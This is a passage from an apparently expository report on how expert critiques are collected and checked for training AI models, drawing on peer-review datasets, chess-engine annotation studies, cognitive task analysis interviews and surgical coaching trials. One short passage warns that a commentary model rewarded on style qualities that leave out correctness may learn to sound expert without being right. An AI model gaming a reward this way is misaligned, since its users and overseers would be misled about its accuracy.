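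Detecting habits like these requires an outside measure of quality, and peer review has only rough ones. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with how often each submission had been cited. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers probably explains part of the difference, as it does for agreement about top grant proposals. Citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is.

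### Collections of reviews and the models trained on them

PeerRead, which Dongyeop Kang and colleagues released in 2018, was the first large public collection of peer reviews for research on language. It has about 14,700 draft papers with acceptance decisions, and 10,700 reviews of some of them. NLPeer (2023) contains more than 11,000 reviews of about 5,000 papers from five venues. Neither dataset records whether the reviewers were right.

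ReviewCritique (2024) adds some of this missing information. Experts went through reviews of language-technology papers piece by piece, marked the parts they considered deficient and explained why. Developers can use these marks to train a model on only the sound parts, or to test whether a model can recognise bad criticism. The marks are still opinions, and a collection in which authors had corrected the alleged errors and rerun their experiments would be stronger evidence.

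OpenReview, the website where several conferences publish their reviews, has a much larger supply, which developers have used to train models to write reviews. OpenReviewer (2024), trained on 79,000 reviews, gave scores much closer to those of human reviewers than general chatbots did, which tended to be too generous. This helps predict how a conference will react to a paper, but a model can match reviewers' harshness without finding what is wrong with the paper.

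CycleReviewer, presented in 2025, predicted papers' scores with an average error about 27% smaller than individual human reviewers'. This is limited evidence of expert judgment, because single reviewers are a weak standard. With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated, someone who gave every paper the conference's average score would predict the mean of two other reviewers about as well as a real reviewer does. The expected squared error is 1.28 + 1.27/2 = 1.92 for the constant guess and 1.27 + 1.27/2 = 1.91 for the reviewer. Much of a model's advantage could therefore come from its scores being less noisy than a reviewer's. Testing whether a model finds errors planted in papers would be more informative, because it can't pass by staying close to the average score.

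Conference decisions are also easier to predict than paper quality. *The Review Lottery* (2026) fitted a statistical model to data from ICLR, another machine learning conference. The model separated accepted from rejected papers with a score of 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also simulated two committees of three reviewers each and reproduced the 23% disagreement that NeurIPS found in 2021. So a model can accurately predict one committee's decisions even if another committee would reverse many of them.

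Another problem is that language models wrote part of the newer collections. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain.

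A developer who trains on these reviews as expert critiques is partly training on text written by other models. The reviews may also make experts look more consistent than they are. If 21% of reviews are AI-written and spread randomly across papers, about one in five papers with four reviews has at least two AI-written ones. Those two may agree because similar models wrote them, and an agreement statistic would count this as reliability. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid the problem, but they contain no criticism of methods developed since.

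## Chess and Go engines as a check on expert commentary

Engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, now play chess and Go far better than any person, so they can check expert commentary on both games. If a grandmaster writes that a move wins, anyone with an engine can test the claim in seconds. When a peer reviewer calls a method unsound, by contrast, often the only check is another reviewer's opinion. An engine can test whether a comment is correct, but not whether it faithfully reports the expert's reasoning.

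### How an engine checks a comment

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then gives the position a value in pawns, which is positive if White is better. The loss from a move by White is

loss = value after the best move − value after the move played

Go engines usually give a winning probability or a lead in points instead, but the calculation is the same.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, chose different ninth moves for White. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, it retreats to e3, and the pawn on h6 weakens the defence of Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, White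 later gives up the queen (worth 9 points) for a knight and a bishop (worth 6 together) and still has the better position.

Suppose the grandmaster had commented, "I played Be3 because it develops a piece, and it is the best move here." Suppose also that an engine values the position at +0.5 after Bg5 and +0.2 after Be3. The comment and the values are invented, but the third row of the table comes from Schut and colleagues.

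| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Be3 develops a piece | Look at the board | True |
| Be3 is the best move | Compare the values after Be3 and Bg5 | False, with a loss of 0.3 |
| The queen sacrifice works because Black's pawn is on h6 | Evaluate the position without the pawn on h6 | True, since White would then be losing |
| The grandmaster played Be3 because it develops a piece | An engine can't check this | Unknown |

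So an engine can check some reasons as well as verdicts, by changing one feature of the position and evaluating it again.

The answer depends on how far the engine looks ahead. The queen sacrifice ends 11 half-moves into the line. An engine that searches 12 half-moves would stop just afterwards, with White three points down, and would have to estimate whether the attack on Black's king makes up for the deficit.

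Engines can also disagree with each other. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko list the values that ten programs gave one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca, each searching 12 half-moves deep. The values ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, so the programs disagreed about who was better. With engines like these, a loss of 0.3 would be weak grounds for calling a comment wrong. Modern engines are much stronger, but small losses still deserve caution. Only endgames with few pieces can be judged with certainty, because programmers have computed tables of perfect play for them.

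### Ranking the world champions

In *Computers choose*, the best-known early use of engines to judge experts, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world champions. They used the engine Crafty to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from title matches and calculated each champion's average loss per move. Capablanca had the lowest average loss, partly because he tended to play simple positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally difficult positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

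In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) objected that the chess engine Crafty was too weak to judge champions. Searching 12 half-moves, Crafty scored a rook capture by Bobby Fischer as a 0.41-pawn error, although Riis says it was the only clear win. It scored a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top 20 moves. An editor who had relied on Crafty to check notes praising these moves would have replaced correct comments with wrong ones.

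Many readers had also objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions. In a letter answering them, which they wrote independently of Riis's article, Guid and Bratko argued that a weak engine can still rank players correctly. If a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability c, and there are n equally tempting inferior moves, the engine will agree with the player with probability

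p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

With c at 0.7 and n at 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are lower than the true rates but rank the players correctly.

This defence doesn't extend to checking single comments. In the same example, the engine's move differs from the best player's 36.7% of the time, and the player is right in 74% of those cases. If the engine found the best move 99% of the time, the player would be right in only 8% of them. Filtering comments one by one therefore requires a much better engine than comparing averages does.

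The formula also assumes that the engine's errors are independent of the player's style, one of the points Riis disputed. When Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with a stronger engine, Rybka 3, Capablanca still came first and Wilhelm Steinitz last, but Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than before. Riis seems to have been right that Crafty undervalued some kinds of play, though this had little effect on the overall ranking.

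His other objection applies even to a perfect engine. In theory, every chess position is won, drawn or lost. If several moves all keep the draw, none is objectively better than another, and the best choice depends on which one the opponent is likely to answer badly. A comment such as "a good practical try" may therefore be correct about a move that an engine scores lower. Testing such a comment would require a model of how people play, such as Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of players at different skill levels.

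### Annotation by result

Chess players complain of "annotation by result", in which a commentator who knows how the game ended praises the winner's moves and finds fault with the loser's. The complaint is plausible, since this would be a form of outcome bias. Players also tell many stories of engines refuting famous annotations. But these stories don't show how often engines refute annotations or whether the mistakes favour winners, and the studies of chess commentary described below tested neither.

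Average losses show how misleading a match result can be. Kramnik won the 2006 world championship match against Veselin Topalov. Guid and Bratko found that in the games at the normal time limit, Kramnik's average loss was 0.1220 pawns per move and Topalov's was 0.1328, a difference of about half a pawn over 50 moves. A commentator who described the match as fine moves by Kramnik and errors by Topalov would have been explaining the result more than the play.

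Researchers could measure the bias by taking moves that an engine judges to be similarly costly, say a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 pawns, and comparing the comments on eventual winners' moves with those on eventual losers' moves. If commentators praised 40% of the winners' moves and 20% of the losers', the game's result probably influenced them. The moves need to be similar in quality because winners play better moves on average. Comments made during live games would be a useful comparison, since the commentators didn't yet know who would win.

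### Wrong comments and faithful ones

The grandmaster who moved the bishop to e3 may have chosen the move because it develops a piece. If so, the invented comment is wrong to call the move the best, but faithful about why the grandmaster played it. Conversely, a player who checks a game with an engine before publishing it may write, "I played Bg5 to provoke the pawn to h6", having noticed that point only during the check. That comment would pass the engine test but be unfaithful.

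Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the players. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded where expert players looked as they searched for the quickest checkmate. Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes the position, which contained a five-move checkmate that every good player knows and a less familiar one in three moves. In an earlier experiment with the same position, all the players quickly found the familiar checkmate and then said they were looking for a shorter one. Half of the international masters found it, but only 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest of the three groups. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, every player found the shorter one.

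The eye-movement study used new groups of candidate masters. Like the earlier players, those who saw the position with both checkmates failed to find the shorter one. They said they had looked for it, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the checkmate they had already found.

People can think about a square without looking at it, so eye movements alone wouldn't prove that the players' account was inaccurate. But the effect of moving one piece shows that the familiar idea stopped them from finding the better one. A player who wrote "I looked for something quicker, and there isn't anything" would be sincere, but wrong about both the position and how thoroughly they had searched.

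Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found limits to this effect when they tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In a problem where the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that part of the board. The experts who found a better move gradually looked away from it. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. This suggests that experts are most at risk of missing a better option when their first idea is good enough, but the evidence is limited because only one problem had a familiar move that was good.

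People writing critiques are often in this situation. The physician who notices the missing apixaban dose already has enough reason to reject letter A. If she adds that the rest of the letter is fine, she may believe she checked it when she was still thinking about the apixaban, so her criticism deserves more trust than her approval of the rest.

### Commentary as training data

Chess players have written a lot of commentary for one another, and researchers began training models on it well before the recent work on reward models. In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues collected games with comments on individual moves from the online chess forum GameKnot and trained a small model to write similar comments.

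In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 annotated Go games and used the comments to study game-playing networks. From a network's internal state, they could predict whether a human comment on the position would mention terms such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. This worked even for a network trained by reinforcement learning. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. The experts' vocabulary evidently refers to real features of these games. A particular comment can still be wrong, since a commentator can mention a real threat and misjudge how much it matters.

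Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used an engine to improve the comments of GPT-4o, a general language model from that year. Their method has three steps:

1. Stockfish 8, an older engine, scores 200,000 positions for concepts such as king safety. For each concept, a simple classifier learns to tell high-scoring from low-scoring positions by the internal state of a neural engine, Leela Chess Zero.
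2. For a new move, the method compares the concept scores before and after it, and picks out the concepts that changed most.
3. GPT-4o receives those concepts along with the engine's evaluation, and writes the comment.

Five club players with good ratings judged comments on 50 moves. The table shows the average correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comments | Correctness | Words per comment |
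|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 15.6 |
| The 2018 model trained on forum comments | 0.63 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and the concepts | 0.60 | 28.5 |

The forum comments were far from reliable, and a model trained on them was about as accurate as they were. This was partly because the model wrote little, for example only that Black moves his queen to a safe square.

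The engine's evaluation helped GPT-4o surprisingly little. The evaluation is a number that shows whether a move is good but not why, so GPT-4o still had to make up the reasons. Adding the concepts helped more, mostly by removing simple errors. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces was 46% for GPT-4o alone, 28% with the evaluation and 20% with the concepts as well. Part of that improvement may come from a list of possible captures that Kim and colleagues also put in the prompt. The share that misjudged the move or position as a whole stayed at about a third. Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they face the same difficulty in turning an evaluation into an explanation.

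Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, in which a GPT model with access to an engine's evaluation rates comments for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. They suggest using it as a training objective. The judge seems to overrate GPT-4o's unaided comments, giving them 0.79 for relevance where the human judges gave 0.49. For the forum comments, the two scores were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.52).

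*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a model trained to comment on single moves and whole games. Its reward is a language model's ratings of the same four qualities, which do not include correctness. The judge may still give false comments lower ratings on one of those qualities, but a developer who rewards only these four risks training a model to sound like an expert without being correct. In chess, the developer could avoid this risk by using an engine to check at least the claims about which moves are good.

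### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to pass knowledge from an engine, AlphaZero, to experts. AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so they searched its internal states for patterns that distinguished its chosen plans from inferior ones. They called these patterns concepts and kept only those that helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. They also dropped concepts that positions from human games could account for just as well.

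Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

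The grandmasters never received a description of any concept. Schut and colleagues describe a few in the paper but warn that these descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. The experiment therefore suggests that experts can learn from well-chosen examples even when nobody can say exactly what the examples have in common. However, the examples included solutions showing how AlphaZero would continue, not just a verdict.

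It is less clear that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They may only have realised that the puzzles called for unnatural moves. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They also didn't give any grandmaster a written explanation with the solutions, so the study can't show whether explanations add anything to examples for players at this level.

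One grandmaster missed the idea behind an AlphaZero move when solving the puzzle, but after seeing the solution explained clearly that the move stopped a knight move and protected a pawn. A good explanation of a known answer is therefore weak evidence that the expert would have found the answer.

### Why few professions have such a referee

Engines can check expert commentary in chess and Go because both players can see the whole position, the rules settle who has won, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. It can also return to any position and try a different move. A hospital can't send the same patient home twice with different discharge letters, and physicians may disagree about what a good letter is for. Programming and mathematics come closest to chess, because software can test a program and check a formal proof.

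Chess could still help researchers measure how much harm wrong critiques do in training, which matters in other professions too. Researchers could use a strong engine to sort forum comments into correct and incorrect ones, then train models on equal numbers of comments, with 0%, 20% or 40% of them wrong. The results wouldn't transfer exactly to discharge letters, but they would give a company some idea of how much to spend on having a second physician check the first one's critiques.

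## Interview methods that draw out more than a written critique

An expert writing a critique may leave out something important because nobody asked about it. Psychologists who study skilled work use interviews to recover such omissions. *Cognitive task analysis* covers methods of finding out what experts notice, know and aim for while they do a difficult job. Most of these methods are interviews, though researchers sometimes also watch people work or read their documents.

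*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the two most widely used versions of the method. The shorter one starts with a diagram of the task. The expert then answers questions about the difficult parts, and the researcher can tabulate the common errors and the cues and strategies that help. The other, the *critical decision method*, concentrates on one real event. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 in a project with fire commanders for the US Army, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website.

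### Four passes through one event

The interviewer asks the expert to recall an event in which she made the decision herself and her actions affected the outcome. Researchers usually want a hard case. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, hospital consultants recalled a patient whose referral to intensive care had caused disagreement between specialties. The interviewer then goes through the event four times.

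For the discharge letters, the event could be the physician's choice of B over A. The answers in this table are invented.

| Pass | What the interviewer does | What the physician might add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an event | Hears the whole story without interrupting, then asks what happened before and afterwards | She liked letter A at first. A month earlier, another patient had bled after a letter left out a dose change. |
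| Build a timeline | Tells the story back, asks for corrections and marks the turning points with her | She missed the omission when she read A. She saw the new dose in B and went back to look for it. |
| Probe the turning points | Asks what she noticed, expected and wanted, and what else she considered | Family doctors here renew prescriptions straight from the last hospital letter. She considered sending A back for one extra line. |
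| Ask "what if?" | Asks what a novice would have done, and what she would do if the facts were different | A new doctor would have passed A because it reads well. If A had given the dose, she would have chosen it. |

In her written critique, she said only that letter A leaves out the apixaban change and that the patient may bleed. The timeline also shows that she found the omission by comparing the letters, so a reviewer who sees only letter A might miss it. A company could respond by giving reviewers the medication chart.

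Her last answer is a prediction that researchers can test by adding the dose to letter A, and few written critiques contain anything as easy to check.

The probes may help less with her feeling that letter A gives a wrong impression of the patient, but asking where in the letter the feeling began might lead her to the sentence that caused it.

### What neonatal nurses said

The best-known application concerns premature and sick newborns, whose infections are hard to spot early. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to interview neonatal intensive care nurses, who named signs of infection missing from the literature of the time. The project's grant application, in the research database Grantome, describes a plan to summarise the interviews in a profile of nurses' decisions and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate it. Such an evaluation can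 show whether nurses recognise their own work in the profile, but not whether the signs predict infection.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of the bowel and killed 20–40% of the babies who developed it. Early treatment matters, but the early signs look much like those of an immature digestive system. Militello's team interviewed 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five with one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Each interview took one and a half to two hours.

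The nurses described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a case in which they had suspected it wrongly, and one in which they had missed it or blamed something else. These questions are a sensible precaution, since an expert asked for one memorable case will probably choose a success.

The interviewers divided each story at the points where the nurse's view of the baby changed, which gave 117 assessments. Coders then recorded how worried the nurse was at each point and which signs she mentioned. The table shows how often nurses mentioned three early signs, as a share of the assessments at each level of concern.

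| Sign | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Fluid left in the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |

All three came up less often at the highest level of concern than at level 2, probably because more alarming signs had appeared by then. The nursing textbooks that Militello consulted often listed early and late signs together, but the interviews produced a sequence. One or two early bowel signs made a nurse watch for more. Two or more together with signs of infection usually made her call a doctor or the nurse in charge, and a late sign such as a hard abdomen meant the baby needed immediate attention.

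A critique of a single case would be unlikely to contain that sequence, because it would cover only the signs that one baby had. So the interviews recovered knowledge that the textbooks lacked. Two coders agreed well on which signs the nurses had mentioned, with a kappa of 0.81, but less well on what the nurses had done, with a kappa of 0.50. Good agreement means that the coders read the transcripts alike, but the nurses could still have been wrong about the disease.

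A sign that comes up in many stories of sick babies may be just as common in healthy ones. Suppose that 5% of babies in intensive care develop the disease, and that a swelling belly occurs in 80% of those babies and 30% of the others. A baby with a swelling belly then has a probability of disease of

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 12%

Finding the 30% requires the records of all the babies. The nurses' stories aren't enough, because nobody asked about the babies whose bellies swelled for a day without worrying anyone.

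One of the infection signs on Militello's list is "look of the baby". Interviews of up to two hours with a trained interviewer produced no better description of this part of the nurses' knowledge. Deleting it as too vague would be a mistake, because more recent research in neonatal intensive care units found that staff's overall impression of how ill a baby was predicted infection, though imperfectly, while the signs that made them meet to discuss a possible infection did not. A developer could keep that impression as a score even if nobody can explain it.

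Militello also found few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, which surprised her. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies, and with only five nurses in the less experienced group, she could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt experts' answers when they are asked what a novice would miss. Those answers are opinions about novices, whom experts may underrate. Giving the same cases to some novices would be a way to check.

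### Training people on what interviews produce

If the interviews capture real expertise, people who learn from them should perform better. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined studies comparing courses built on cognitive task analysis with courses whose content came from other sources. Brown and colleagues report that the analysis covered 20 studies and found an average advantage of 0.871 standard deviations (Hedges' g) for the courses built on cognitive task analysis. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee on one of these courses would do better than about 81% of trainees on the other courses.

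That is a large effect for any kind of teaching. But there were only 20 studies, and the effects varied substantially with the interview method and the setting, so the average is a poor guide to what one company would gain. An interview-based course may also be newer, longer or better organised than the course it replaces. Unless a study controls for these differences, some of the advantage may come from them rather than from the experts' knowledge.

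The meta-analysis measures only whether the interviews are useful to people, not whether the experts accurately described what they do. A surgeon might describe a more careful procedure than the one she performs, and trainees could still learn a great deal from her description.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

The critical decision method depends on memory. An alternative is to have the expert talk while she works, before she has anything to remember. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the main theory of such reports, complained that psychologists condemned them all as "introspection". They distinguished three levels:

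- At level 1, people say aloud what they are already thinking in words, as when someone multiplies two numbers under their breath.
- At level 2, they put into words something they have in mind in another form, such as an image.
- At level 3, they explain or describe their thinking, which means searching for information they would not otherwise have needed.

Only the first two count as thinking aloud. The physician reading letter A might say, "Pneumonia... home on Friday... continue her usual medication... fine." If she is asked to explain as she reads, she might say, "I'm checking the medication because that's where letters usually go wrong." To give that explanation, she has to ask herself why she is checking the medication, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that answers to such questions can be unreliable.

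In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared the performance of people who talked during a task with that of people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Every kind of verbal report tended to make people slower.

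The improvement is an average over many tasks, and the jam experiment, in which tasters who analysed their reasons agreed less with trained tasters, may be an exception. Having to explain each step of a puzzle probably makes people more careful, but liking a jam may not involve any steps. Thinking aloud may have exceptions too, since some studies have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that need a sudden insight.

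Explaining a verdict can change it, as happened in Liu's experiment when judges wrote their reasons first. A company that wants an explanation without affecting the verdict could have the physician think aloud while judging and explain the verdict afterwards.

Unchanged performance doesn't show that a think-aloud record is complete or faithful. Someone could perform normally while saying only a tenth of what she thinks. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can report only what they attend to, so when a quick impression forms without intermediate thoughts, they have nothing to report. Thinking aloud would miss letter A's false impression for the same reason a critique does.

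However, it can catch a different kind of error. In an earlier variation of the example, the physician stopped reading before the last paragraph of letter A and then complained that the letter omitted the dose. A recording would show that she never reached that paragraph, but her critique would not, and an interview the next day probably wouldn't either.

### Memory, leading questions and hours

A nurse who describes the day a baby fell ill already knows the diagnosis, so hindsight may make her remember a slight swelling as the moment she knew. In a study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and choose its key scenes. That is a good way to find turning points, but it could add to the distortion by encouraging them to describe a clearer plot than most emergencies have. Notes or charts made at the time can correct some of these errors,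 at least about what happened and in what order.

The probes can also suggest answers to the expert. Few physicians would say no to "Were you worried about the anticoagulant?", whereas "What did you notice in that sentence?" doesn't suggest an answer. Brown and colleagues recommend that interviewers learn enough about the field to become "quasi-experts", which helps them follow the story but also makes it easier for them to guess what the expert ought to say. When the interviewer retells the story, he should warn the expert that he has probably made mistakes and ask her to correct them. A developer could go further and count a reason as the expert's own only if she mentioned it before the interviewer did.

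Interviews are also slow. The study of emergency commanders recorded more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 people, or about 99 minutes each, not counting the time for analysis. EnGRICH used 12,000 human critiques, and the same number of interviews of that length would take nearly 20,000 hours of experts' time. If a written critique takes ten minutes, one interview takes about as much expert time as ten critiques, so a fair test has to compare it with ten.

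Interviews are therefore more useful for designing the collection of critiques than for replacing it. A company could interview 20 physicians and find that many of them rely on knowing how family doctors renew prescriptions. It could then ask everyone who writes a critique what the next reader will do with the letter. Adding that one question to the form would bring some of what the interviews uncovered into thousands of records.

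### Language models as interviewers

A language model could conduct the interviews at almost no cost per hour, and it can already use much of the vocabulary that a human interviewer has to learn. Little work published in 2025 or 2026 uses a model to interview experts with the critical decision method, or trains a model on transcripts of such interviews. These interviews could plausibly produce better training data, but that is untested.

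Using a model as the interviewer would save the interviewer's time but not the physician's, which costs more. Its questions might also be leading more often than a person's. A model trained on thousands of discharge letters can predict that the anticoagulant matters, and if it suggests this and the physician agrees, the point appears in the transcript as hers even though it came from the model. Another model trained on that transcript would then learn little that it couldn't have learned directly from the interviewing model.

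An experiment could compare three uses of the same amount of physicians' time. One group would write critiques of discharge letters, a second would write critiques and then answer a model's open questions about them, and a third would answer questions in which the model suggests possible reasons. The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's records and test all three on new letters with known errors. Editing the letters would show whether the additional reasons were the ones behind the physicians' judgments.

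## Trials and observation of coaching and guided pointing

An interviewer gets only words from an expert, but a surgeon teaching a trainee can also touch the tissue she means, guide the trainee's hand, or say "stop" just before a mistake. An expert who writes a critique afterwards can only point, by marking words in a text. Researchers have observed experts teaching in these ways and have tested some of the methods in trials. The trials measure whether the teaching is useful to people, not whether the experts' stated reasons are faithful or complete.

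### Teaching a student to see

In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) analyses videos he made at a field school for young archaeologists. When a wooden post rots away, the earth where it stood keeps a slightly different colour. The stain is hard to see, so an archaeologist outlines it with a trowel, a practice Goodwin calls highlighting.

In one scene, a professor is drawing a map of the soil layers while a student calls out measurements. The professor can see where the student is holding the tape measure, so she corrects her before the student has said a number. The professor then tells the student to measure "wherever there's a change in slope". The student moves the tape far to the right, so the professor comes over, points to a place and explains that this is "where it stops being flat".

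The student already knew what a change in slope was, but the words alone had not taught her what counted as one in this particular dirt. If the professor had waited until the next day to write feedback, she would have had only the wrong numbers to go on and might not have known what the student had misunderstood.

Pointing can also make a doubtful interpretation look obvious. Goodwin's other example is the 1992 trial of four police officers for beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. A police sergeant testifying for the defence touched parts of King's body on a video screen and said that a slight bend in one leg and a slight rise of the buttocks were the beginning of aggression. The prosecutor said King was cooperating at that moment. By pointing, the sergeant showed the jury that King had moved, but not that the movement was aggressive. Similarly, an expert's mark on a text shows where she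 saw a problem, but someone else still has to check whether she was right.

### Feedback during an operation

In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and watches a camera image that a trainer can draw on. Wong, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Classification System for Live Surgical Feedback*, recorded 29 robotic operations in which trainees did part of the work. They counted 3,711 pieces of feedback in 69 hours, or almost one a minute. For each, they noted what prompted it, what kind of feedback it was and what happened next.

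In 76% of cases, the trainee visibly changed what they were doing or said something like "okay". The trainer then openly approved of the response in 558 of these 2,819 cases and disapproved in 66. The trainee's response gives the trainer an immediate check that a written critique lacks, but it is a weak measure of learning. A trainee can say "okay" without understanding, or correct a movement and make the same mistake a week later.

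Trainers used visual aids, such as drawing on the screen, about 2.3 times as often when trainees were dissecting tissue as when they were suturing. This makes sense because much of the difficulty in dissection is knowing where to cut. Technical advice with a visual aid was followed by a change or an acknowledgement 11% more often than feedback with no technical advice, compared with only 1% more often for technical advice without a visual aid. But the difference between the two kinds of technical advice was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that pointing helped.

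Live teaching conveys less than video coaching in some respects. Hu, Mazer and colleagues, in *Complementing operating room teaching with video-based coaching*, studied ten senior surgical trainees who also reviewed their operations on video with a coach. *Evolution of the digital operating room* reports that the coaching produced 102.7 teaching points an hour, compared with 63.0 in the operating room. *Intraoperative video recording in otolaryngology for surgical education* adds that such coaching goes into more depth, particularly about surgical decisions. A trainer probably has little time to explain a decision while a patient is bleeding. In recordings of live teaching, trainers may therefore point out many locations but give few reasons.

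### Trials of surgical coaching

In video-based coaching, a trainee and a coach usually watch a recording of the trainee's work together. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 randomised trials with 382 participants. In the nine trials whose final scores could be combined, coached trainees scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than the control groups, which would put the average coached trainee ahead of about 76% of the control group. In ten trials, coached trainees also improved from their starting level by 0.98 standard deviations more than the control groups.

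The size of the advantage depended on what the control group received.

| What the control group received | Advantage of coaching in final score | Advantage of coaching in improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No specific feedback | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| Individual feedback without video | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Training videos, lectures or similar material | not significant | not significant |

The middle row apparently includes trials in which the control group had ordinary surgical training, with whatever feedback that involved. The coached trainees in those trials also got extra time with an expert, so the row may not be a pure comparison between words alone and words with something to point at.

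*Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* (2015) is one of the best-known trials of coaching. Bonrath and colleagues randomly assigned 20 surgical trainees to coaching or conventional training, and 18 finished. Assessors who didn't know who had been coached watched videos of each trainee's first and last operations. By the end, the coached group made a median of 10 technical errors, compared with 18 in the other group, and had a higher median skill score (3.90 compared with 3.60). The coaching included analysis of the trainee's performance, debriefing, feedback and demonstrations, so the trial can't show which of these helped.

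A later trial, *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, compared AI-based coaching in gallbladder surgery with self-study. One measure was how clearly surgeons exposed the structures they must identify before cutting. By the last operation, seven of the nine coached surgeons scored at least 5 on this measure, compared with one of the nine in the self-study group. Because the self-study group had no coach, this trial can't separate the effect of pointing from the effect of words either.

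Two trials in the review by Anderson and colleagues are more relevant. Dickerson and colleagues gave 42 trainees a single coaching session on repairing a broken shinbone, with or without video of their own attempt. Those who saw the video improved more, but the difference was not significant. Phillips and colleagues had 71 students review videos of their own stitching, either with an expert or alone, alongside a video of an expert's stitching. The difference between the groups was again not significant. Both trials were small and used only one session, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

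In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined studies of feedback on many kinds of task and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Surgical coaching seems to do better, since coached trainees improved more than the control group in 13 of the 14 trials that reported improvement. The exception, a trial with 29 orthopaedic trainees, found no difference between coaching, watching one's own video alone and getting no specific feedback. One of the 13 is doubtful. In that trial, which had 16 students, the coached group improved more by the students' own ratings, but the uncoached group improved more by the teachers' ratings, and neither difference was statistically significant.

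Wagner-Menghin, de Bruin and van Merriënboer (2020), in *Communication skills supervisors' monitoring of history-taking performance*, note that criticism works best when it concerns the task and doesn't affect the learner's self-confidence. This is good advice for teachers, but a critique is unlikely to make a language model worse by hurting its confidence. Models can learn the wrong thing from feedback for other reasons, as when an overaggressive critic led a model to abandon correct answers.

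### Showing where someone else looked

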